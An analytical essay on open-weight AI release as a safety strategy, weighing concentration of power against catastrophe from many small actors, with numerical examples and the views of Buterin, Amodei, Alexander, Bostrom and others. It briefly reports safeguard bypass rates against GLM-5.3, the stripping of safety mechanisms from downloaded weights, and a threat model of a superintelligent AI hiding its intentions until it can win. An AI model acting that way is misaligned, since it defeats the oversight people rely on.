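# Spreading AI capability at the cost of control, as a strategy for safety

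## What is traded for what

Supporters of spreading AI capability at the cost of control think the world would be safer with many fairly weak AI users whom nobody can supervise than with a few powerful developers whom a government could in principle supervise. In practice, the dispute is mostly about whether companies should publish their most capable AI models for anyone to download. Supporters worry about a handful of firms or states dominating everyone else, while critics worry about the one user among millions who sets out to cause a disaster.

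Two companies with models that could attack software faced the choice in 2026. In the spring, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, working cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to the company's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). On 14 August, the Chinese developer Z.ai presented GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities. Z.ai at first withheld the files needed to run it, because the model had become better at finding security holes than planned, but published them on 28 August, according to the German news site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

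A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it, cap that use, close accounts, repair safeguards, investigate abuse and, as a last resort, discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that a developer has none of them over a downloaded copy. Z.ai gave them up, whereas Anthropic kept them and left its users dependent on it. Vonk (2026) writes in *Open weights, no brakes* that users like having a model on their own machine because nobody can take it away, reprice it or quietly change it. Vonk also concedes that the same property removed the controls on GLM-5.3.

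### Control, diffusion and small actors

*Controllability* here means how far someone (a developer, a government, a court) can monitor, restrict or withdraw an actor's use of AI. This is separate from whether the AI obeys its user. A downloaded model may do exactly what a criminal asks, and nobody can control the criminal's use of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines controllability more broadly, as the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do, and warns that it has no agreed measure. The narrower notion has no agreed measure either, and it varies by degree and applies at more than one level. For example, Anthropic can cut off a customer, but keeping its service closed doesn't settle whether any government can effectively supervise Anthropic.

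A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces and that turn an input into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways of sharing a model from closed to open. The most closed option is for a company to keep the model to itself. The next steps are a chat application, a connection for other people's software (an API), a service that lets customers retrain the model on the company's machines, and downloadable weights. The most open option is to release the weights, data and code without restrictions. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Most of these models are not fully open source, because their developers keep back the training data and code.

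Releasing a model openly is also irreversible. Hosting sites can remove it, which deters casual users, but people who saved a copy can keep it and pass it on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls open release one-directional: a developer can release a closed model later but cannot undo the release. A developer who is unsure keeps more options by waiting. This argument is less persuasive to someone who thinks waiting lets power accumulate in the wrong hands.

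*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability to many independent holders. A chatbot with a hundred million users doesn't meet this definition, because a single company can change the terms for all of them overnight. The strategy needs holders who can also modify the model. Someone with the weights can train the model further on new examples, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it for cheaper hardware, build it into an agent that operates other software, and give the result to others, all without the developer's knowledge. The distinction is a little blurred in practice because, as Tse and colleagues note, customers who retrain a hosted model can also override its guardrails, though the host can still close the account.

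People who use open-weight models still depend on a few large developers choosing to keep publishing them. Someone who has the weights of GLM-5.3 can keep using it without Z.ai. But Bengio and colleagues report that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so anyone who wants a better model has to wait until Z.ai or another company publishes one.

A *small actor* is an individual or group without the resources of a state or a large company. Tse and colleagues sort the users of a frontier open-weight model into four tiers: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers who can adapt a model on modest hardware, professional teams able to retrain it fully, and well-resourced actors comparable to a developer's own team. Small actors fill the first two tiers and some of the third. Hardware holds many of them back, since GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, a requirement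 KIberblick called brutal. But they can rent computers from a cloud provider. Skill is a weaker barrier than it looks, because once a professional team has stripped out the safeguards and posted the altered model, an ordinary user only has to run it.

*Concentration risk* is the danger that one or a few actors gain lasting dominance over everyone else through AI. This goes far beyond the problem of an uncompetitive market. Tse and colleagues credit open weights with lowering barriers to entry and countering the concentration of AI capability in a few rich firms. That is a real benefit, but a competitive market in AI services could exist even if one laboratory or government were far ahead of the rest, so evidence about competition is only partial evidence that open weights reduce concentration risk.

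The *offence-defence balance* is how much an attacker must invest relative to a defender to reach a given chance of success. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines it for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so the balance for hacking may differ from the balance for biological attack.

### Weaker than whom?

Under this strategy, the many uncontrolled users are supposed to be weak. They could be weak compared with the leading developers (*relative weakness*), which would keep them from dominating anyone. Or they could be weak in absolute terms, below the *catastrophe threshold*, the level of capability at which a single holder could cause irreversible mass harm. Only absolute weakness rules out a catastrophe. The definition specifies irreversible harm because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a severe disaster from which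 society recovers differs from a permanent loss, and evidence for the first doesn't establish the second.

An invented example shows how much the two kinds of weakness can differ. Suppose a single score measures what a model can do. The best closed model scores 100 today and gains 10 points a month. The best open-weight model is always six months behind, so it scores 40 today. The catastrophe threshold is 200.

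| Month | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 | Neither |
| 10 | 200 | 140 | 60 | Closed only |
| 16 | 260 | 200 | 60 | Both |
| 22 | 320 | 260 | 60 | Both |

In month 16 the open-weight users are exactly as far behind as they were at the start, but any one of them can now cause a catastrophe. The six-month delay doesn't depend on capability growing in a straight line. If the open model in any month equals the closed model of six months earlier, it passes every fixed level of capability six months after the closed model does. A different *frontier lag* (the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones) would change only the date when open-weight users reach a given level. Six months is a round number, at the low end of a 2025 estimate that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release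 Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) cites.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats a model's performance as dependent on how much its developer spends on computing power, with better chips and algorithms increasing the performance each dollar buys every year. A given level of performance therefore gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it, but the biggest spenders also get more performance from the same budget. In the paper's example, a large investor reaches an unspecified "Capability X" first, a mid-sized company second and an individual last, by which time the large investor is far above it. The curves are conceptual, with no measured slopes. The paper also starts by assuming that everyone uses only models they trained themselves, whereas publishing a model's weights lets the individual use it without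 having to train one.

The example would come out differently if progress hit a ceiling or the threshold moved. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller actors to catch up with the leaders if there is a ceiling, so their relative weakness would fade, and if the ceiling lay below the threshold, nobody would ever cross it. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a capability is tolerable depends on how well a society can withstand the harm, so better defences can raise the threshold. If they raise it by 5 points a month from its start at 200, the closed model crosses in month 20 and the open one in month 32, which doubles the defenders' head start from six months to twelve. If the threshold rises as fast as the models do, neither model ever crosses it. Much of the long-run case for diffusion depends on something like this happening, and a stable gap between open and closed models is no evidence that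 it will.

The relative weakness of open-weight users is also a problem for the strategy's supporters. If the leading developer stays well ahead of these users, the concentration risk that motivated the strategy remains. Pilz and colleagues add that even a small lead can bring outsized rewards in direct competition. Closing the gap would make domination harder, but it would also bring the small actors past the threshold sooner.

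The distinction also affects release rules. Tse and colleagues propose lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, which is a relative test, and suspending the release of any model that crosses fixed "red lines", which is an absolute one. The two tests may well give the same results for today's models. They will give different results as the frontier advances, because a dangerous model eventually falls far enough behind to pass the relative test without becoming any less dangerous.

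### Four combinations

The number of actors and the degree of control are separate questions, and together they give four possibilities. The usual argument compares only two of them: many uncontrollable users and a few controllable developers.

| | Someone can monitor, restrict or withdraw use | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | A developer under effective government supervision, serving selected customers | A developer beyond supervision, or a state or criminal group with stolen weights |
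| Many actors | A hosted service open to the public, with stricter conditions for dangerous abilities | Published weights |

The strategy's supporters compare the bottom right of the table with the top left, but they mostly fear the top right, where a few developers are supposed to answer to someone and don't. Theft leads to the same cell. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they warn that thieves could strip the safeguards from the most capable models without facing the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a company. The appeal of keeping AI in few hands therefore depends on whether supervision and security work, and the comparison with open weights looks quite different if they fail.

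Opponents of open weights also neglect an alternative, in the bottom left, where many people use a capable model and somebody can still stop them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would withhold weights only at the frontier and keep the benefits of openness for less capable systems. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how open each model should be from its demonstrated safety and the risks in context. Tse and colleagues discuss access for vetted researchers and downloads for approved users. These schemes preserve a good deal of outside scrutiny and wide use, but they can't offer the independence from whoever approves access that someone worried about domination wants. Approved downloads are also only partly controllable, since the developer loses technical control of each copy and has to rely on contracts and courts.

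Some apparent compromises only delay full release. Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of staging, in which Z.ai gave access first to vetted security partners, then more broadly, and published the full weights once safety evaluations were complete. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote their framework jointly with Z.ai, so the favourable description comes partly from the company that released the model. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The staging ended with published weights, and GLM-5.3 is now in the bottom right of the table.

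### Diffusion by choice and diffusion by default

A developer is following this strategy if it publishes weights because a world of many uncontrolled holders seems safer. Such a developer would publish even if it could keep the weights secret forever. A developer that publishes only because it expects the capability to spread anyway, and sees no point in holding it back, would not publish in that case and so is not following the strategy.

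Some diffusion happens without anyone deciding on it. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over 1,000 dollars to train in 2017 and about 5 dollars in 2021. Falling costs like these give new actors access gradually, starting with the richest, whereas publication gives everyone access on the same day. Expecting a capability to spread eventually is therefore a weak reason to spread it now. Anthropic expected Mythos Preview's abilities to reach many other models and drew the opposite conclusion, giving defenders a *defender-first window*, a period in which they had the capability before it became public.

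The stronger version of the argument from inevitability concerns what a particular release adds. Bengio and colleagues call this marginal risk, meaning how much a release increases danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If an equally capable model is already free to download, one more adds little. But they also warn that small increases can accumulate. In the numerical example, if a developer publishes a new open model every month, each 10 points better than the last, no single step looks dramatic, but sixteen of them take the open models from 40 to 200.

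This reasoning is also partly circular. Costs would keep falling even if every developer kept its weights private, but it is almost certain that a comparable model will soon be public largely because other developers choose to publish. If each developer releases because it expects the others to, the outcome looks unavoidable to all of them, even though together they could have delayed it.

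## The arguments for many weak actors and for a few controllable ones

Supporters of diffusion seldom state their whole argument in one place. The argument, as pieced together from their statements since 2015, rests on five premises, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Domination by one actor or a few would be irreversible. | How past tyrannies and monopolies ended, and whether AI would remove whatever ended them |
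| Supervision of those few will fail, or they will capture their supervisors. | The record of AI companies and governments under existing rules |
| Spreading the capability prevents anyone from gaining a decisive lead. | How much of a leader's advantage comes from the model and how much from chips, money and staff |
| The many holders stay below the catastrophe threshold, or defences hold against them. | Experiments on what AI adds to small groups, and models of attack and defence |
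| Society can recover from the harms they do cause. | The damage from past attacks and accidents, and how long repairs took |

Opponents of diffusion often accept that domination might be permanent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that an automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that professional soldiers would be more likely to object to. Opponents and supporters of diffusion disagree mostly about what follows from this danger.

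Suppose that lasting domination and a catastrophe would be equally bad. Let D be the chance of domination and C the chance that a small actor causes a catastrophe, both over the same period. Spreading the capability is then safer if

D(few) − D(many) > C(many) − C(few)

The left side is how much diffusion reduces the risk of domination, and the right side is how much it adds to the risk of catastrophe. C(few) is above zero because thieves can steal weights and criminals can trick hosted models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that diffusion cuts the risk of domination over twenty years from 10% to 4%. This six-point reduction is worth having if diffusion adds less than about 0.3% a year to the chance of a catastrophe. At 0.5% a year, the added risk reaches about 9.5% over the twenty years, and diffusion makes the world more dangerous. Nobody has measured either side, and someone who thinks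 domination is nearly certain without diffusion would accept a much higher yearly risk.

The case for diffusion depends most on the premise that holders stay below the catastrophe threshold or that defences hold. If supervision of the few turns out to work, diffusion was unnecessary, but if small actors can cause catastrophes and nothing stops them, diffusion leads to disaster. There would then be no hope of recovery, because the threshold marks irreversible harm. The premise also has to stay true of every holder for as long as copies exist. Supporters differ over whether they rely on limits to what people can do with a model or on what everyone else can do in response.

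### Dr. Evil and the Model T bomb

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that meant to give its work away. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained why in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk said the choice was between many AIs and a small number, and he thought many was probably good. Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that the good majority of humanity keeps such people in check now, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He said nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else.

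Altman was relying entirely on defence. He told Levy he expected the technology to surpass human intelligence, so he can't have thought its users would be weak in absolute terms. Whether many AI systems would restrain one another is an empirical question, and the majority can stop an attacker only if it can act before the damage is done.

Alexander answered with a parable set in the 1920s, in which the world's elites fear that whichever country controls the uranium will rule everyone. Their physicists find a bomb that can be built from car parts without uranium, but a mistake in building it destroys half the planet. The elites send the instructions to every household, and the world ends within a week, before any country can gain a monopoly. In the parable, spreading the weapon does prevent a decisive lead, but its premise is that every household is above the catastrophe threshold, which is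 the point in dispute.

Alexander was more worried about carelessness than malice. He imagined a race between a Dr. Good, who tests an AI until it is safe, and a Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. If Dr. Good publishes her discoveries before finishing the tests, Dr. Amoral can use them immediately, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon an untested AI is run. On this view, the premise about the threshold has to cover well-meaning holders of AI as well as terrorists. Alexander conceded that openness would be valuable if AI progressed slowly and people could easily control it, because then nobody could exploit being the only owner.

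Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, considered the same danger in a 2016 email that the programmer Simon Willison later quoted. He argued that if AI improved explosively and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, a position that amounts to wide use without diffusion. He took the "open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from the results, and he considered sharing the science useful in the meantime for recruitment. The unscrupulous person he described would be a large actor, since few people own that much hardware.

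In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander explained why part of this objection had weakened. In 2016 he and others had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a leading laboratory. In practice, progress takes enormous computing power, so someone who has an open-weight model can use it but cannot improve it much. This makes Dr. Amoral less likely to win the race, but it does not protect against someone who can do enough harm with the model as it is.

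### Sharing the technology and building the defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a more developed case in his December 2025 essay "Balance of power". He starts from economies of scale. If an organisation with twice its rival's resources can achieve slightly more than twice as much, it will be further ahead next year, and its lead will keep compounding. Two things limited this in the past. Large organisations were clumsy, and their ideas and techniques leaked to competitors. Buterin thinks both limits are weakening, because automation lets a small team run a worldwide operation and proprietary technology lets billions of people use a product that they can't control or modify.

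One of Buterin's remedies is for governments to "mandate more diffusion" by pushing companies to share their technology or build to common standards. Another is *adversarial interoperability*, which means making a product that works with a dominant company's product without that company's permission. An example would be an independent app for reading a social network.

Buterin accepts that when more actors can do catastrophic harm, one of them is more likely to do it. His answer is *d/acc*, short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration: developing protective technologies, such as secure software and better detection of new diseases, faster than dangerous ones and making them available to everyone. The strategy is therefore safe only if defences keep raising the catastrophe threshold as open models improve.

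A company can publish model weights in an afternoon, but replacing insecure software in hospitals or improving the air in public buildings takes years. A rule that mandates diffusion could therefore spread dangerous capabilities before these defences are in place, unless it includes a delay. Much of Buterin's programme avoids this problem. Independent apps and common standards reduce the power of large companies without giving anyone a more dangerous model, so a person could support them and still want frontier weights kept private.

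### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar policy from a different starting point, that AI is a technology like others before it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends *resilience*, the capacity of a society to absorb and limit harm, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They consider *nonproliferation*, or keeping the capability from spreading, infeasible and probably counterproductive, according to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). For instance, a rule that keeps fraudsters away from one model fails as soon as they find another, but a mail provider can block a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

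Their resilience measures fall into four groups: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and policy skills that defence requires, taking steps that would help however AI develops, and taking steps suited to a world in which AI stays under human control. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, summarises Kapoor's other objections to extraordinary interventions: they restrict people for harms that haven't happened, burden people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass ordinary government.

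This is the best argument for diffusion where attacks are frequent and survivable, because each attack teaches the defenders something. It is less convincing for rare catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and put no probabilities on the others, but the case for nonproliferation is about unlikely outcomes. They also expect a slow transformation. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Hospitals and banks do adopt new tools slowly, but attackers don't have to go through procurement and can start on the day of release.

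They acknowledge that resilience needs investment from far more people and institutions than nonproliferation does, and that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. The 2026 follow-up warns that policymakers who don't invest may have to fall back on nonproliferation anyway, in a more onerous and less effective form. So even two of the strategy's most careful defenders make it depend on defences that governments have mostly not funded.

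### The open letter of July 2026

Companies took up the argument when it began to affect their business. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, Microsoft published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not.

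Most of the letter is about prosperity. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On safety, they point out that intruders can breach closed models and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, so relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want defenders to have models as capable as the attackers' and many independent researchers to look for flaws. They admit that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

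The letter's evidence about defence comes from cybersecurity and open-source software, where finding a vulnerability and fixing it can be parts of the same job. The letter contains nothing about biological weapons, and it treats concentration mainly as a lack of competition, not as a route to lasting domination. Its request that protections respond to "real and demonstrated harms" is reasonable for harms from which people recover, but if the first demonstration is a catastrophe, the protection comes too late. Many signatories sell chips or cloud computing and gain when customers run their own models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models.

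Other supporters care more about power than markets. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), published by the Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation describes a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses a hosted chatbot, the provider can read her questions and a government can demand them. Many people under authoritarian rule also lack the bank cards that hosted services require. For her, the entire benefit of an open model is that no one can monitor or withdraw it. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the assistants activists need, so his argument depends on fairly capable open models, though not necessarily the most capable ones.

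The computer scientist Andy Konwinski also fears concentrated power in AI, but he rejects "openness at all costs". In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he cites an Anthropic policy of silently degrading some answers when users seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. He proposes a well-funded research commons, where independent scientists could work near the frontier with public and philanthropic money. A person can therefore believe that supervision of a few companies is failing and still not want every model published.

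### The case for a few controllable developers

Both sides warn of irreversible harm, but the two dangers become irreversible at different times. Publishing a model can't be undone, even immediately afterward. A government that has supervised five companies badly can still supervise them better, or order a release, until someone uses the advantage in AI to seize power.

Bargaining and deterrence also get harder as the number of parties grows. Two nuclear powers have one relationship to manage, nine have 36, and a thousand holders of a comparable weapon would have 499,500. Deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose, and among a thousand holders there may well be one who is anonymous or doesn't mind dying. A treaty among them fails if a single party refuses. Nick Bostrom generalises this worry in his vulnerable world hypothesis, which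 says that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world is governed very differently.

Defenders could try to control materials instead of models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei supports mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, but cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He sees screening as a supplement to AI safeguards, not a replacement. If a weapon needs only common materials, policing them could require more surveillance than restricting the models.

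Amodei's central argument is that AI could break the link between the skill needed for mass murder and the restraint that usually accompanies it. Mass murder requires both motive and ability, and today few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has years of training, a disciplined character and a good career to lose. A disturbed loner has none of these, but a sufficiently capable AI could guide the loner through the work. In a hypothetical population of 100 million, one person in 100,000 wants to commit mass murder and one in 10,000 has the skill. If the two traits are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.1, and it rises to 1,000 if AI gives everyone the skill.

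Amodei concedes that even people with the motive and a useful model may never try, and calls this the best objection to his view. His example also involves people renting a hosted model, so a closed model is safer only to the extent that its provider notices and stops them.

Amodei still wants outside oversight of these few companies. His June essay proposes that outside experts test the most powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and that the government be able to block their release. He adds that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. In "Our position on open-weights models", a statement posted on Anthropic's website on 27 July, he denies that the company has ever advocated a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.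 A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists, because it is unlikely to apply to them.

The statement contradicts the open letter on one main point. Amodei doesn't accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the reverse in biology, where an attacker might quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials while defence takes years at best. He wants tests before release to settle such questions, and says they would work only if they were global and included China. That condition is hard to meet, and the American part of it was already in doubt in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*, the White House had reportedly told AI companies that it would exempt open-weight models from its planned testing.

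The same month, the investor Gavin Baker argued that concentrating powerful AI could be more dangerous than distributing it. Amodei called this a "false choice" in a post on X on 15 August, arguing that fair institutions can limit the powerful, just as courts protect people better than mobs do. He also disputed that distributing AI prevents a decisive lead. In his view, AI concentrates power because more computing produces better models, and open weights only shift some of that power to whoever owns the most chips.

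His point about chips can be taken further. Suppose a company and a hobbyist both have the same published model, but the company can run 100,000 copies while the hobbyist runs one. The company is still far more powerful, so publishing the model has done little to prevent domination. But if one copy is enough to guide a person through making a weapon, having only one doesn't make the hobbyist less dangerous. Publishing weights could therefore bring small actors up to the catastrophe threshold while leaving them far too weak to counterbalance large ones.

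Slowing the leaders would avoid that problem. Willison reports that on 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei would slow the best models but not those catching up. In the earlier numerical example, if the closed model gained 5 points a month instead of 10 and the open one stayed six months behind, the gap between them would eventually shrink from 60 points to 30. The open model would also reach the catastrophe threshold in month 26 instead of month 16. Small actors would be closer to the leaders, but once the slowdown reached them, they would be less capable on any given date than they would have been without it. Someone would have to be able to enforce the slower pace.

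Enforcement is the weak point in the case for a few controllable actors. Preventing the spread of dangerous models requires detecting and stopping secret training projects, and as training gets cheaper, the surveillance has to reach more people. That takes a very powerful state or alliance, which is the kind of actor that supporters of diffusion fear.

### Waiting for a small disaster

In August 2026, Alexander declared himself neutral. He doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, but would rather let this become clear than spend political effort on a ban. He would make an exception for AI takeover, since a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it could win. He thinks human misuse will come with warnings. He expects criminals with open models to do billions of dollars of damage and governments to then step in, because the public hates preparing for disasters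 but readily overreacts after one.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and classic agents such as anthrax don't spread from person to person. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one would be enough to provoke a ban. Alexander acknowledges the strongest counterargument, that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking alone would alarm people enough.

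Some arithmetic shows how much depends on these expectations. Going from a twofold to a thousandfold increase takes about nine doublings. Suppose that attacks visible enough to serve as a warning occur at random, at a steady average rate. For two invented rates, the table gives the chance that no such attack happens before the increase reaches a thousandfold.

| Time for AI to double an attacker's effectiveness | Length of the interval | No warning, at one visible attack every two years | No warning, at one every eight years |
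|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.2 years | 33% | 76% |
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 11% | 57% |
| 12 months | 9.0 years | 1% | 33% |

The incompetence of bioterrorists reassures Alexander, but it also makes the warning less likely. If bioterrorists make one attempt every two years, and three in four fail so completely that nobody notices the AI's part in them, the right-hand column applies. A fourfold increase in attempts would offset the unnoticed failures, so his argument depends heavily on his expectation that attacks will become more frequent.

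Damage may also not grow smoothly with an attacker's ability. With anthrax, a slightly better attacker kills slightly more people. But an outbreak of a contagious disease dies out unless each patient infects more than one other person on average, so a small improvement in the attacker's work can make the difference between a failure nobody hears about and a pandemic. Alexander's examples of events that made the public react include two large disasters, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and COVID-19.

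A warning also helps only if the response to it works. A ban after the first deaths could stop later, more capable releases, but it wouldn't recall the models already downloaded, and an American ban wouldn't bind the Chinese developers who, as Alexander notes, make the best open models. His plan is reasonable for hacking, where attacks are common and gradual, but for contagious diseases it is a gamble that a small outbreak will come before a catastrophic one.

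### Who would pay for open models

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, objects that open weights would reduce private investment and eventually leave the state to provide leading models. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. If anyone can download the model, rivals can sell access to it without paying to train it, and investors have less reason to finance the next one. A country that still wants leading models would then have to fund them from taxes.

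If Ball is right, diffusion undermines itself, because users would hold current models independently but depend on a government to decide which new ones to build and whether to publish them. Some supporters already ask for public money, in Konwinski's case for the research commons and in the open letter for computing power and shared training data, although neither proposes that the state take over.

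The objection is weaker where a company makes its money from something other than the model. A chip manufacturer can give models away because every user needs chips, and a cloud company can because users rent its computers. Such companies could keep investing in models, but those able to afford it would mostly be the owners of computing power, and Amodei expects open weights to shift control to that same group.

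## Models of many actors who could each cause a catastrophe

Diffusion is worth its risks only if the yearly chance of a catastrophe stays low enough. That chance depends on how many people could cause one and how likely each of them is to do it. Most attempts to reason from these two quantities have been about nuclear or biological weapons, but the same arithmetic applies to any weapon.

### Easy nukes

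An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one. In this scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the method in the 1930s and tries to keep it quiet. To persuade his colleagues not to publish, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, some of the students forced out will work out what the danger is. Confiscating glass and batteries becomes politically possible only after a few cities have been destroyed, and by then people have hidden supplies of both. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance and police raids.

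Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

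He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity might recover from either, so this bar is lower than the catastrophe threshold, which requires irreversible harm.

A technology's danger depends on both how easy it is to use and how destructive it is. If a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities probably survive. Bostrom expects that civilisation would fall within a few years if the same team could spend that year making a germ that kills billions after a single release. With easy nukes, one person probably couldn't devastate civilisation, but hundreds of people could, without coordinating, if each destroyed a city. The catastrophe threshold misses this case because it concerns what a single holder can do, and enough holders below it could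 together do comparable damage.

Bostrom's hypothesis also covers dangers from a few powerful actors. If a new technology let a state destroy its rival's nuclear weapons by striking first, two governments might go to war just because each feared the other, and keeping weapons away from individuals would not prevent that.

### Bostrom's remedies and his critics

Bostrom considers stopping technological development, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more closely, and governing states globally. He thinks a general halt would be unrealistic and a disaster in itself, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive before the dangers or soon after them. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc programme has much the same aim.

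Changing motives would do little to reduce the risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who would destroy civilisation if they could, would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, it changes the outcome in 5–10% of cases.

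This leaves policing and global governance as Bostrom's general remedy for too many dangerous individuals, although they involve the concentration of power that supporters of diffusion fear most. He imagines a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers watch the flagged recordings and can send a drone or the police. He thinks a state may have to build such a system in advance, because it might get only hours or days of warning. He also admits that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by the wrong ideology might permanently end political progress.

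He also suggests partial measures that are easier to accept. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. Hosted AI models use the same arrangement.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts the premise that small groups are becoming more destructive. In a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing this, whether with guns, germs, planes or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. Sandberg calculated that a nuclear weapon is about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and noted that the heavier weapons need big support teams. This is good evidence against a gradual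 move towards easy nukes, but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, since in Bostrom's story nobody could have predicted the result of Szilard's experiment from a trend.

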